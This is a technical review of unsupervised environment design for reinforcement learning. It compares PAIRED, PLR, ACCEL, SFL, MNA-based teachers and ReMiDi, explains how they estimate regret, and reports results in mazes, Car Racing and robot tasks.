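The original maze experiments used a grid of 13 by 13 cells inside a border of walls. The adversary placed the learner, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks, one at a time. The learner could see only a 5-by-5 area. For comparison, Dennis and colleagues trained a minimax adversary by removing the antagonist from the same system. They also trained populations of minimax adversaries and learners, which was their closest approximation to POET. Finally, they trained a learner in mazes with randomly placed walls.

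The measure of progress was solved path length, the length of the shortest route through a maze that the learner had completed. Across five random seeds, it kept growing only with PAIRED, reaching about 15 steps. With both forms of minimax training, it stayed at about the same level as with domain randomisation. But the measure depends on the teacher as well as the learner, because a learner can't complete a long route if its teacher never builds a solvable maze that requires one.

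Tests on mazes that no teacher had built are therefore more informative. Dennis and colleagues designed several by hand and ran each trained learner on them without further training. The two with the longest names to live up to, Labyrinth and Maze, gave these success rates:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

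Each figure comes from ten attempts by each of five trained learners, so PAIRED's learners solved Labyrinth 20 times out of 50 and Maze 9 times. Five learners are a small sample, but PAIRED also had a large advantage on a third difficult layout with 16 rooms. All the methods did well on the simplest layouts, although minimax training was significantly worse on one with 50 blocks. PAIRED was a clear improvement in 2020, but its learners still failed most attempts on the hardest mazes. According to Mead and colleagues, methods that replay high-scoring random levels have since tended to outperform teachers like PAIRED's.

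In an experiment by Dennis and colleagues, a minimax adversary made a simulated hopping robot's task impossible. The adversary applied extra twisting forces to the robot's joints, and each level was a sequence of these forces. The learner first trained for 100 iterations without interference. The researchers then raised the adversary's maximum strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 iterations. Once the minimax adversary reached full strength, the learner's reward fell to zero and stayed there. PAIRED's adversary could apply equally strong forces, but it had to leave the antagonist able to move, and its learner kept earning reward. The learner trained with PAIRED also coped better when the researchers later varied the robot's mass and friction.

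### Impossible levels that regret doesn't rule out

Regret removes the reward for impossible levels, but an untrained adversary may still build them by accident. Dennis and colleagues ran into this with an alternative maze encoding, in which the adversary went through all 169 cells in order and put the learner, the goal, a wall or nothing in each. The average solved path length was about 2, compared with about 15 for the encoding they kept. They attributed this to a random adversary being more likely to produce impossible mazes under the alternative encoding. Both learners then fail everywhere, so the regret is always 0 and the adversary gets no signal about what to change.

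They offer this as a hypothesis, and another property of the encoding could have contributed. Placing the learner or the goal a second time moved it to the new cell. An adversary acting at random would keep moving both and usually leave them close together, within the last few cells of the grid. Either way, the encoding determined what the adversary built before it had learned anything, and Dennis and colleagues advise choosing an encoding that produces feasible levels when the adversary acts at random.

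Gur and colleagues took that approach with websites. If an adversary could combine arbitrary page elements, it might put a "First Name" label above a box meant for a username, and no learner could tell what to type there. They therefore gave the adversary 40 ready-made components, such as a labelled text box or a menu, that fit together safely. They also added a second term to its objective that encouraged it to use fewer components while the agents were failing and more once they were succeeding. The components prevent one kind of ill-posed task, but they also exclude any website that can't be built from them.

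Impossible levels can also reappear when a teacher estimates regret without an antagonist. Mead and colleagues use the learner's value function, a network that predicts total future reward from the current situation. Their method adds the reward already earned to each prediction along the learner's path and uses the highest sum to estimate the achievable reward. If the network overestimates the learner's chances in a walled-off maze, the maze appears to have high regret even though its true regret is 0.

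They fix this by giving a score of zero to any level the learner has never solved. This removes impossible levels without having to prove them impossible, which often takes too much computation. It also removes solvable levels that the learner has not yet solved, even though their regret is high.

### When the instruction doesn't fit the grid

A maze is impossible if the goal is cut off. When the teacher also chooses what the learner has to do, there are many more ways for a task to be impossible. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2026) studied a learner that receives an instruction with each grid, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. The instruction is a reward machine, a chart of stages in which a specified event, such as standing in front of a ball, moves the learner to the next stage. The learner earns a reward of 1 for completing the last stage and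 nothing before that.

The grids had up to six rooms and 20 objects, and the instructions had one to five steps, drawn from 889 possible events. When the researchers drew grids and instructions independently, only 2.7 per cent of the pairs were solvable. A single impossible step, such as opening a red door in a grid with no doors, makes the pair unsolvable. Even if each step were feasible half the time, independently of the others, a five-step instruction would be feasible only about 3 per cent of the time.

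Earlier research on instructions of this kind largely avoided the problem. An extended version of *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) points out that those studies used at most 20 events and grids where the learner could encounter all of them. Random pairing therefore worked well, and the experiments gave no sign that it would fail in a larger space.

The proposed remedy is ATLAS (Aligning Tasks and Levels for Autocurricula of Specifications), which scores the grid and the instruction as a pair. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) illustrates why joint scoring matters with a related problem, in which a teacher chooses an environment and another player for the learner to face. Picking the highest-regret environment and the highest-regret player separately gives a combination with a regret of 0.4, while searching over combinations finds one with a regret of 0.6.

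ATLAS draws pairs at random and lets the learner attempt them. It scores each pair by its regret, estimated from the gap between the highest return so far on that pair and the value function's predictions. It stores high-scoring pairs in a buffer, and the learner trains only on those. An unsolvable pair never yields a return above 0, so it has little chance of a high score. In Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' experiments, the solvable share of the buffer rose steadily to nearly 100 per cent. The stored pairs also became more complex, with more rooms, objects and steps.

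A second version of ATLAS also edits stored pairs. It can add a room, move an object, replace an event in the instruction or add a step. If an attempt ends partway through an instruction, the program can shorten the instruction to the stage the learner reached, which gives a pair that the learner's attempt has shown to be solvable. It rarely made this kind of edit because few attempts qualified.

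Performance was better when the program made more edits at a time. The standard setting was seven to ten edits, and performance fell by about 15 per cent with three edits and by about 40 per cent with one. It also dropped significantly when the program could edit only grids or only instructions. One plausible reason is that a new instruction may need an object that the grid lacks, so a useful change often has to alter both.

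Learners trained with ATLAS solved about 90 per cent of 150 hand-designed test problems, averaged over the middle half of the results. Learners trained on random pairs did far worse, and solved almost none of a large set of randomly generated problems. ATLAS worked less well when the training instructions could be completed in several ways. Success on the hand-designed problems then fell by about 35 per cent, though it was still much higher than with random pairing.

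Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then changed the random generator so that instructions could mention only objects present in the grid. This raised the share of solvable pairs from 2.7 to 83.4 per cent. Domain randomisation now matched ATLAS, at about 91.6 per cent on the hand-designed problems, while ATLAS improved by only 1 to 3 per cent. Most of ATLAS's original advantage seems to have come from discarding impossible pairs rather than from matching the difficulty to the learner.

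A developer who can write such a generator may not need an adaptive teacher for problems like these. But checking that the objects exist doesn't guarantee that every pair is solvable, since the key to a locked door may be somewhere the learner can't reach. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that ruling out such cases may require solving each problem while generating it.

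## Why do curricula drift towards tasks that are too easy?

A teacher that avoids impossible levels can still generate levels that are too easy. In a car-racing game, PAIRED's adversary settled on simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist couldn't. Later teachers dropped the antagonist and estimated regret from the learner's own predictions, but these estimates were often high for levels the learner had already mastered.

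### Simple tracks in Car Racing

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) adapted the game Car Racing so that a teacher could design the tracks. The teacher chooses up to 12 control points, and the program turns them into a smooth closed loop. The learner sees the car from above and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. It earns reward for each new piece of track it covers and loses a little at every time step. The final test used 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, which are too intricate to describe with 12 points.

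PAIRED's learners did worse on these circuits than learners that had trained on random tracks. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) traced what happened during training. Early on, the adversary found tracks on which the antagonist did much better than the protagonist. The protagonist's returns then levelled off while the antagonist's stayed high, and after about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler. At 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive a simple round track. The antagonist drove such tracks easily, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same data.

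The protagonist's regret on these tracks reflected a real gap between the two agents. PAIRED is meant to favour the simplest level that the protagonist fails, on the assumption that the protagonist will then learn to solve it. Here it didn't learn, so the adversary kept earning reward for the same kind of track and had no incentive to build a harder one. Mediratta and colleagues blame the order of the early tasks, from which the protagonist never recovered.

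Mead and colleagues describe another way the antagonist can keep levels simple. In their maze with a key and a locked door, the antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so both will probably fail a layout that requires an unfamiliar skill. The estimated regret is then close to 0, as it is for an impossible maze. PAIRED's adversary therefore had little incentive to put the door across the only route, and its learners did extremely badly on test mazes that required the key.

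PAIRED's advantage over domain randomisation in the original maze experiments also depended on an unequal number of blocks. Dennis and colleagues let PAIRED's adversary place up to 50 blocks but gave domain randomisation only 25. When Jiang and colleagues gave both methods 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation.

### Entropy collapse and its repairs

The adversary also has a hard learning problem. It makes dozens of decisions to build a maze and receives a single reward at the end, so it can't tell from the reward which walls mattered. Both learners keep changing, so the same maze can earn a different reward later.

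Under these conditions, the adversary tends to settle on a few designs too early. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its choices evenly and zero when it always makes the same choice. Mediratta and colleagues found that the adversary's entropy collapsed well before training ended. In one experiment, the adversary could place up to 60 blocks, but its mazes became sparser as training went on.

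They tested three repairs. The first adds an entropy bonus, a term that rewards varied choices, to the training objectives of the adversary and both learners. The second is behavioural cloning, in which the protagonist also learns to imitate the antagonist's actions. This makes sense in PAIRED because the adversary looks for levels that the antagonist can already solve, so the protagonist has an expert to copy. In a two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist. The third repair replaces the learned adversary with a program that randomly edits levels and keeps those with the largest performance gap between the two agents.

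The table gives the average return on the Formula One circuits and the average success rate on 12 test mazes. The last row shows the strongest competing method in each experiment, either robust PLR or ACCEL. Both start from random levels.

| Training method | Car Racing, return | Mazes, 25 blocks | Mazes, 0 to 60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With one-way cloning | 129 | 18% | 49% |
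| With two-way cloning | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Competing method | 531 (robust PLR) | 64% (robust PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) |

The entropy bonus made a large difference in all three experiments. In Car Racing, it restored the complexity of the tracks and, combined with two-way cloning, beat robust PLR. But because the adversary and the learners all received the bonus, the results don't show how much of the gain came from more varied levels and how much from learners exploring more.

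Cloning was less reliable. In the mazes with up to 60 blocks, two-way cloning alone cut PAIRED's success rate by about half, possibly because copying makes the two agents more alike and so shrinks the gap the adversary uses to find useful levels. Mediratta and colleagues note that in the 25-block mazes the agents already earned similar returns, so the antagonist had little to gain from copying the protagonist. In the mazes, no version of PAIRED had a higher average than the competing methods, though each result comes from only five runs. The search-based teacher did worse there than PAIRED with the entropy bonus.

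Jiang and colleagues had tried a different fix in 2021. In REPAIRED, their version of PAIRED, the adversary still builds levels, but each agent trains only on stored levels with high estimated regret. In Car Racing, REPAIRED did significantly better than PAIRED but worse than domain randomisation.

### Choosing among random levels

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced in 2021, avoids the adversary's learning problem by not training a level builder at all. It generates levels at random and keeps the promising ones in a buffer. Each round works as follows:

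1. With a fixed probability, often one half, the program picks a stored level. Otherwise it generates a new one at random.
2. The learner plays the level and trains on it.
3. The program scores the level from that attempt.
4. If the level is new and the buffer is full, it replaces the stored level least likely to be replayed, provided it has a higher score. If the level came from the buffer, the program updates its score.

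The chance of replaying a stored level depends on its score and its age:

P(replay) = (1 − ρ) × P(score) + ρ × P(staleness).

P(score) gives more weight to levels with high scores. For example, if each level's weight is 1 divided by its rank, the levels in a buffer of four get shares of 48, 24, 16 and 12 per cent. P(staleness) gives more weight to levels that the learner hasn't played for a long time, because their scores may be out of date. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between P(score) and P(staleness).

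Jiang and colleagues then made a change that seems wasteful. In robust PLR, the learner still plays new random levels so that the program can score them, but it trains only on replayed ones. The reason is that training on random levels can favour a policy that does well on typical levels and badly on rare ones. They prove that, at equilibrium, ordinary PLR's largest regret exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

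2 × (highest return − lowest return) × (1 − p),

where p is here the share of training on replayed levels. With returns between 0 and 1 and p at one half, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. In robust PLR, p is 1 and the bound is 0. The proof assumes that the teacher knows the true regret and that training reaches an equilibrium. In practice, robust PLR did significantly better than PLR on the Formula One circuits, with half as many training updates.

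ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds editing to PLR. It takes levels that scored well, makes small random changes such as adding or removing a wall, and scores the results. Levels can become more complex step by step, so ACCEL doesn't have to rely on generating a good complex level from scratch by chance.

All three methods depend heavily on the score. If the score ranks mastered levels too highly, robust PLR has no random levels in its training to dilute the error, and ACCEL will produce variations on levels that are already too easy.

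### How the scores misjudge regret

The original PLR used a score that did not correspond to regret, so Jiang and colleagues turned to two others that approximate it more closely. Both rely on the returns that the learner's value function, V, predicts. The first, positive value loss (PVL), starts from the error in each prediction:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, rₜ is the reward and γ is the discount factor. A positive δₜ means that the step turned out better than the learner predicted. PVL adds up the errors from each step to the end of the episode, replaces negative totals with 0, and averages the results over the T steps of the episode:

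PVL = (1/T) × Σₜ max(0, Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ)

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later errors get.

The second score, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), compares the predictions with the highest return the learner has achieved on the level so far, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) × Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ))

A simple example shows how these scores can go wrong. Suppose the learner gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, rewards are not discounted, λ is 1, and the learner's prediction stays the same throughout an episode. PVL for one episode is then the actual return minus the predicted return, or 0 if the difference is negative. The table gives averages over many episodes.

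| Level | Prediction | True regret | Learnability | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a learner always gets a return of 1 on one level, so it has nothing left to learn there, but it predicts a return of only 0.4. Positive value loss (PVL) and MaxMC both score this level 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The learner solves a second level half the time and correctly predicts an average return of 0.5. A success there beats the prediction by 0.5 and a failure counts as 0, so PVL averages 0.25, while MaxMC is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both scores therefore rank the mastered level above the half-solved one.

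If the predictions were accurate, neither score would have this error. In this simplified setting, PVL would equal p(1 − p), the formula for learnability. MaxMC would equal 1 − p, the true regret, for any level the learner had solved at least once.

MaxMC fails on a solvable level that the learner has never solved, even when the learner's predictions are accurate. R_max is 0, so the score is 0 minus the predicted return, which can't be positive unless the prediction is negative. A maze with the goal walled off gets the same score. MaxMC therefore keeps impossible levels out of the buffer, but it also can't identify a hard solvable level until the learner solves it.

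The learner often sees only a small part of a level, so an easy maze and a hard one may look the same to it. This can prevent further training on a mastered level from correcting a low prediction and lowering the level's score. If the learner predicts a return of 0.5 everywhere, for example, PVL is half the success rate, so it is highest for mastered levels. MaxMC is 0.5 for every level the learner has ever solved, whether it succeeds once in a hundred attempts or every time.

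### How many of the replayed levels were already mastered?

Rutherford and colleagues looked for this problem in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot uses laser range readings to drive around walls to a goal. They took the best learner trained by PLR with MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate from 0 to 1. They then reran the learner on these levels and compared the scores with its success rate and with learnability.

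MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often ranked alongside half-solved ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor predictions are the cause, since the robot sees little of its surroundings.

They also examined the levels in the buffers during training. The figures are averages over training for three runs of each method:

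| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Learnability can reach 0.25, so an agent could learn almost nothing from the typical stored level. ACCEL's buffers held the easiest levels, even though its levels tended to have the most walls. Those walls required little complicated steering, so judging difficulty by the number of walls would have made the curriculum look harder than it was.

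Rutherford and colleagues tested whether regret itself was the problem by building a teacher that used only solvable levels and scored each by the learner's failure rate, which is close to true regret in this setting. It trained robust learners, which shows that a teacher can do well with an accurate measure of regret in a domain where the usual estimates fail. This teacher isn't practical, because it requires knowing which levels are solvable, and the same score did poorly when impossible levels were included. Replacing MaxMC with learnability inside PLR and ACCEL also improved both methods' results, which is further evidence that the scoring was the main problem.

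### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' own solution, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures success rates directly and doesn't use the value function to choose levels. It repeats four steps:

1. Generate a large number of random levels, 5,000 in JaxNav.
2. Run the current policy on each level for 2,000 steps without training, and record its success rate p.
3. Compute p(1 − p) for each level and keep the highest-scoring ones, 100 in JaxNav.
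4. Train on the chosen levels for 50 updates, then discard them and start again.

In some domains, SFL also mixes new random levels into training. The levels it chose in JaxNav had a mean success rate of 0.59 and a mean learnability of 0.22.

Rutherford and colleagues tested SFL in four domains. In JaxNav with one robot, all methods had similar average success rates on random levels, but SFL's learners did better on the levels where each method's learners were weakest. In JaxNav with four robots, SFL clearly outperformed PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation, and neither PLR nor ACCEL beat domain randomisation. In Minigrid, the standard maze environment, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, and SFL had an advantage only on the worst-case levels. In XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals change from task to task, SFL beat PLR and domain randomisation. ACCEL did not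 apply there because the tasks came from a fixed database.

In XLand-Minigrid, SFL consistently chose tasks with fewer rules than average. A curriculum of simple tasks is therefore not necessarily too easy if the learner still fails some of them.

SFL's advantage comes partly from excluding levels with a success rate of 0 or 1 and partly from how it scores the rest. When SFL gave all the remaining levels the same score, it did worse than when it scored them by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, but it still beat the existing methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Moving the peak of the score from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 slightly improved the results in JaxNav, but moving it to 0.99 led to poor results.

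SFL's main drawback is the extra simulation. In JaxNav, each selection round takes 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million steps, while the 50 training updates that follow use about 6.6 million. The researchers' simulators ran thousands of levels at once on graphics processors, and the selection rounds needed no gradient calculations, so the extra time was often small. A run with one robot took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL and 84 for robust PLR. With four robots, SFL took about 38 per cent longer than ACCEL. Because the researchers matched the methods by training updates, SFL also had more computing time in that comparison. The selection rounds would take much longer with a slow simulator or a real robot.

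SFL relies on learnability, so it is limited to tasks with a clear success or failure. Rutherford and colleagues also considered only deterministic environments. For tasks with a range of scores, they suggest using the variance of the learner's returns on a level, but they didn't test this. SFL also works only if random generation produces enough useful levels.

### A regret estimate for harder levels

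Mead and colleagues returned to estimating regret in January 2026. They argue that PVL is a poor guide to difficulty because it rewards levels on which the learner does better than it predicted, while on a hard level the learner is more likely to do worse. Their alternative, maximised negative advantage (MNA), measures how far the learner falls short of the best prospects it had during an episode.

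Suppose the learner predicts a return of 0.5 at the start of a maze. It comes close to the goal, where its prediction rises to 0.9, then takes a wrong turn and runs out of time with a return of 0. Over the whole episode, the shortfall is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. With λ at 1, PVL would be 0, because the result was never better than predicted. In general, MNA looks ahead n steps from step t and computes

shortfall = (highest value of reward so far + predicted future return) − (reward over n steps + predicted return after them).

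It then averages the shortfall over different values of n and all the steps in the episode. MNA scores a level at zero if the learner has never solved it, so, like MaxMC, it can't identify such a level. But once the learner has solved a level, MNA can give it a high score even if the learner usually fails.

MNA also made it possible to train a level builder again. Mead and colleagues' DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation) fills in each cell of the maze only when it comes into the learner's view. The teacher can then be rewarded for individual decisions based on what the learner does next, rather than only through one score for the whole maze. The table shows average success rates on hand-designed test levels over eight runs. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the learner pushes boxes onto marked squares.

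| Teacher and score | Maze | Maze with key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

In the maze with a key, PLR solved only 3 per cent of the test levels when it used PVL as its score, while a learner trained on random levels solved 52 per cent. Changing only the score to MNA raised PLR's result to 84 per cent. The score also mattered for DEGen, which never beat domain randomisation and usually did worse when it used PVL or MaxMC.

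These results support Rutherford and colleagues' criticism of the older scores, though the two papers share three authors. They are less favourable to learnability as the replacement, because SFL beat domain randomisation in both kinds of maze but did much worse than MNA when the maze had a key. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final result of an attempt may not provide enough information in such mazes, whereas MNA uses the whole path.

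In Sokoban, MaxMC did much better than MNA when combined with ACCEL. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and many of the solvable ones are probably hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that a preference for easier levels may help under those conditions. ACCEL could also add or remove one box at a time, so it could raise the difficulty gradually.

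DEGen's advantage was clearest in large mazes. When trained on 17-by-17 mazes with a key, DEGen and PLR with MNA scored almost the same, at 78 and 77 per cent. At 21 by 21, DEGen reached 80 per cent and PLR only 43, probably because random generation rarely puts the door where it matters in a maze of that size. But DEGen took about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL for the same number of learner updates. It also requires information about which parts of a level the learner can see, which is straightforward to get on a grid but much harder in a three-dimensional game or on a real robot.

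## Can learning stall when the teacher measures regret exactly?

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can stall even when the teacher knows the exact regret on every level. This happens because regret compares the learner with the best policy for one particular level, and that policy may rely on facts about the level that the learner can't observe.

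### Regret that no learner can remove

Suppose two levels each have a corridor that ends in a fork. The goal is on the left in one level and on the right in the other, but the learner can't see it, and the levels look identical. The learner gets one choice and earns 1 if it turns toward the goal and 0 otherwise. The best policy for each level always turns toward that level's goal, so no single policy is best for both. If the learner turns left with probability q, its regret is 1 − q on the level with the goal on the left and q on the other. The larger of these is never below 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only when q = 0.5.

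This pair of levels is A. Level B is a maze that the learner solves 70 per cent of the time but could learn to solve every time.

| Level | Best return | Learner's return | Regret now | Regret it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, goal on the left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 (if it must cope with both) |
| A, goal on the right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 (if it must cope with both) |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

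A teacher that picks the highest regret chooses A every time. If the learner starts to favour the left, for example with q = 0.6, its regret on the right-hand level rises to 0.6. The teacher then picks that level, and training pushes the learner back towards an even guess. The teacher never picks B, although it is the only level on which the learner could improve. The worst-case guarantee still holds, because the learner's largest regret is 0.5 and no policy can do better. It would hold even if the learner's regret on B rose to 0.5, so the teacher would not pick B until the learner had become much worse there.

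Beukman and colleagues call this "regret stagnation", and the regret that the learner can't remove "irreducible regret". Dennis and colleagues proved that a minimax regret policy solves every solvable level, but their theorem assumes that one policy can solve them all, so it doesn't apply here.

For a choice between two actions, *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) derives the exact amount. Let δ be the cost of the first action minus the cost of the second, which depends on facts hidden from the learner. Given what the learner has observed,

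irreducible regret = min(E[δ⁺], E[δ⁻]),

where δ⁺ is the amount by which the first action is worse, δ⁻ is the amount by which the second is worse, and each is 0 when that action isn't worse. The result is positive exactly when either action might turn out to be strictly better. At the fork, δ is 1 or −1. If the goal is on the left 90 per cent of the time, the formula gives min(0.1, 0.9) = 0.1, and a learner achieves this by always turning left. But a regret-maximising teacher sets the frequencies itself, and its best choice is the even split, which raises the irreducible part to 0.5.

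Ordinary mazes contain a milder version of this problem, since the best policy takes the shortest route while the learner has to search for it. Under PAIRED's maze reward with a limit of 250 steps, a dead end that wastes 20 steps reduces the reward by 0.9 × 20/250, or about 0.07.

### A stricter objective

Many policies can share the same largest regret, and the minimax rule ranks them equally. Beukman and colleagues' objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP), chooses among them. It begins with an ordinary minimax regret policy and the levels that its teacher picks. It then fixes the learner's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels, and changes its behaviour only in other situations to minimise the largest regret on the remaining levels. This repeats until the teachers have covered every level.

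The formal version describes a situation by a trajectory τ, the sequence of observations and actions so far. Let Θ be the set of all levels, and let T(π, Θ′) be the set of trajectories that can occur when policy π plays the levels in Θ′. The refined game under π and Θ′ has these rules:

- The learner may use any policy π′ that matches π on every trajectory in T(π, Θ′).
- The teacher may choose any level outside Θ′, and its reward is the regret of π′ on that level.

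Let π₁ and Λ₁ be the learner's policy and the teacher's distribution over levels at a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary minimax regret game. For each i > 1, let πᵢ and Λᵢ be an equilibrium of the refined game under πᵢ₋₁ and all the levels that have positive probability under at least one of Λ₁ to Λᵢ₋₁. Policy πⱼ is a BLP policy if every level in Θ has positive probability under at least one of Λ₁ to Λⱼ.

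Beukman and colleagues prove that each refinement leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never raises the largest regret on the remaining levels. The proof works because the new game still allows the old policy, so the learner can always keep it. The overall minimax guarantee therefore still holds.

Because the behaviour is fixed, if B began with the same corridor as A, the learner would have to act there as it does on A, even if this made B harder. Minimising regret afresh in every situation instead can destroy the guarantee, as Beukman and colleagues show with an example. A learner sees a signal that identifies the level correctly 99 per cent of the time, then bets $100 on which of two levels it is in. If it always follows the signal, it wins $98 on average, while the best policy wins $100, so its regret is $2. A learner that minimises its largest regret after seeing the signal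 ignores how reliable the signal was and bets at random, for a regret of $100.

### How ReMiDi works

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is the algorithm that Beukman and colleagues built to find a BLP policy:

1. Train a policy against a regret-maximising teacher until neither can improve.
2. Store the policy and the levels that the teacher uses.
3. Start a new teacher and a new policy. On each level, the stored policies act for as long as the trajectory could have come from a stored level, and the new policy acts after that.
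4. Update the new teacher and policy only from trajectories that could not have occurred on the stored levels.
5. When training settles, store the new pair and return to step 3, until the teachers have sampled every level.
6. Return the combined policy.

In the example above, the first teacher settles on A. The second can't use A because A's observations match stored ones, so it picks B, and the learner's regret on B can fall to 0. The learner still guesses with equal probability at the fork.

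The experiments use a simplified version that trains a single policy, with robust PLR, which replays stored high-regret levels, as the teacher. After a fixed number of iterations (1,000 in the mazes), it opens a new buffer and rejects any level whose whole trajectory matches one from an earlier buffer. If only part of the trajectory matches, the level may enter, but the learner trains only on the part that differs. The maze experiments used four buffers and the other large experiments used two. The program never retrains on old buffers, so nothing strictly prevents the learner from forgetting what it learned from them.

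### Forks, blindfolds and levers

Beukman and colleagues first tested a one-step game with six levels and two actions. When each level had its own observation, an ordinary minimax regret teacher brought regret to 0 everywhere. They then grouped the levels into three pairs, with both levels in a pair sharing an observation. In one pair, the rewards were +1 and −1 and the correct action in one level was the wrong one in the other, so regret could not fall below 1. The rewards in the other two pairs imply that the lowest achievable maximum regret there is 0.175. Over 50 runs, the ordinary teacher soon stopped sampling these two pairs and left their regret higher than necessary, while ReMiDi reached the lowest possible regret on all three.

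The larger experiments used ten runs each and compared ReMiDi with robust PLR and with a minimax adversary that replayed levels with low returns. In the first, half of the randomly generated levels were forks like A, worth +1 or −1, and half were mazes with 25 walls. Each fork had randomly drawn surroundings that the learner couldn't reach, so every fork in the buffer was technically a different level. Guessing at a fork with even odds gives a regret of 1, while regret on a maze is at most about 0.9, so a teacher that measures regret exactly will choose a fork even over a maze that the learner always fails. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on forks and did poorly on the standard test mazes. ReMiDi moved on to real mazes after its first buffer and solved more of the test mazes than either baseline.

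A second maze experiment blinded the learner on half of the levels by setting its observations to zero. Robust PLR again trained almost exclusively on the levels with irreducible regret. Its learners still solved many test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's.

In the lever game, the learner pulls one of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. Some levels show the answer and give a reward of +1 for the correct lever and −1 for a wrong one. Others hide the answer and give +10 or −10. A random guess on a hidden level has an expected return of about −9.7, so its regret is about 19.7, while regret on a visible level is at most 2. Learners trained with ReMiDi and Robust PLR both found the hidden lever about once in 64 attempts, which is the best possible. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's learners always pulled the correct lever, but Robust PLR's learners failed because they had almost never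 trained on such levels.

The last experiment used four simulated robots. On some levels the robot had to walk while the program distorted its movements. On others it had to guess the correct sign of one action, earning +10,000 if it was right and −10,000 if it was wrong. Beukman and colleagues could not compute exact regret for walking, so they treated the return of a policy trained without distortion as the best achievable return. The table gives the return for undistorted walking over 100 steps, with standard deviations.

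| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 ± 2 | −19 ± 14 | 67 ± 19 | 126 ± 68 |
| Minimax adversary | −49 ± 4 | −16 ± 3 | 86 ± 15 | 148 ± 67 |
| ReMiDi | 257 ± 35 | 321 ± 16 | 193 ± 2 | 344 ± 21 |

These differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues built the environments to contain a lot of irreducible regret, and in the lever and robot tasks they gave the unlearnable levels much bigger rewards. They also left out domain randomisation, which selects levels at random. In the fork experiment, it would have spent half of training on real mazes, so this method, though simpler than ReMiDi, might also have done much better than robust PLR.

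Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They suggest this is because a single policy could often do well on every level, and because inexact regret scores made the problem less severe. The second explanation can't hold for every regret score, because MaxMC with accurate predictions would score each fork at 0.5, its exact regret.

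### What it costs, and what came after

ReMiDi has to check whether a trajectory could have occurred on an earlier level. In the experiments, it did this by repeating the learner's actions on every level in the previous buffers. Each maze buffer held 256 levels, so by the fourth buffer a new level could require up to 768 comparisons. Repeating actions works only in a deterministic simulator. For other simulators, Beukman and colleagues suggest storing the random seed as part of the level, or training a model to estimate how likely a trajectory is, but they tested neither. The theory also requires each game to reach equilibrium and may need as many rounds as there are levels.

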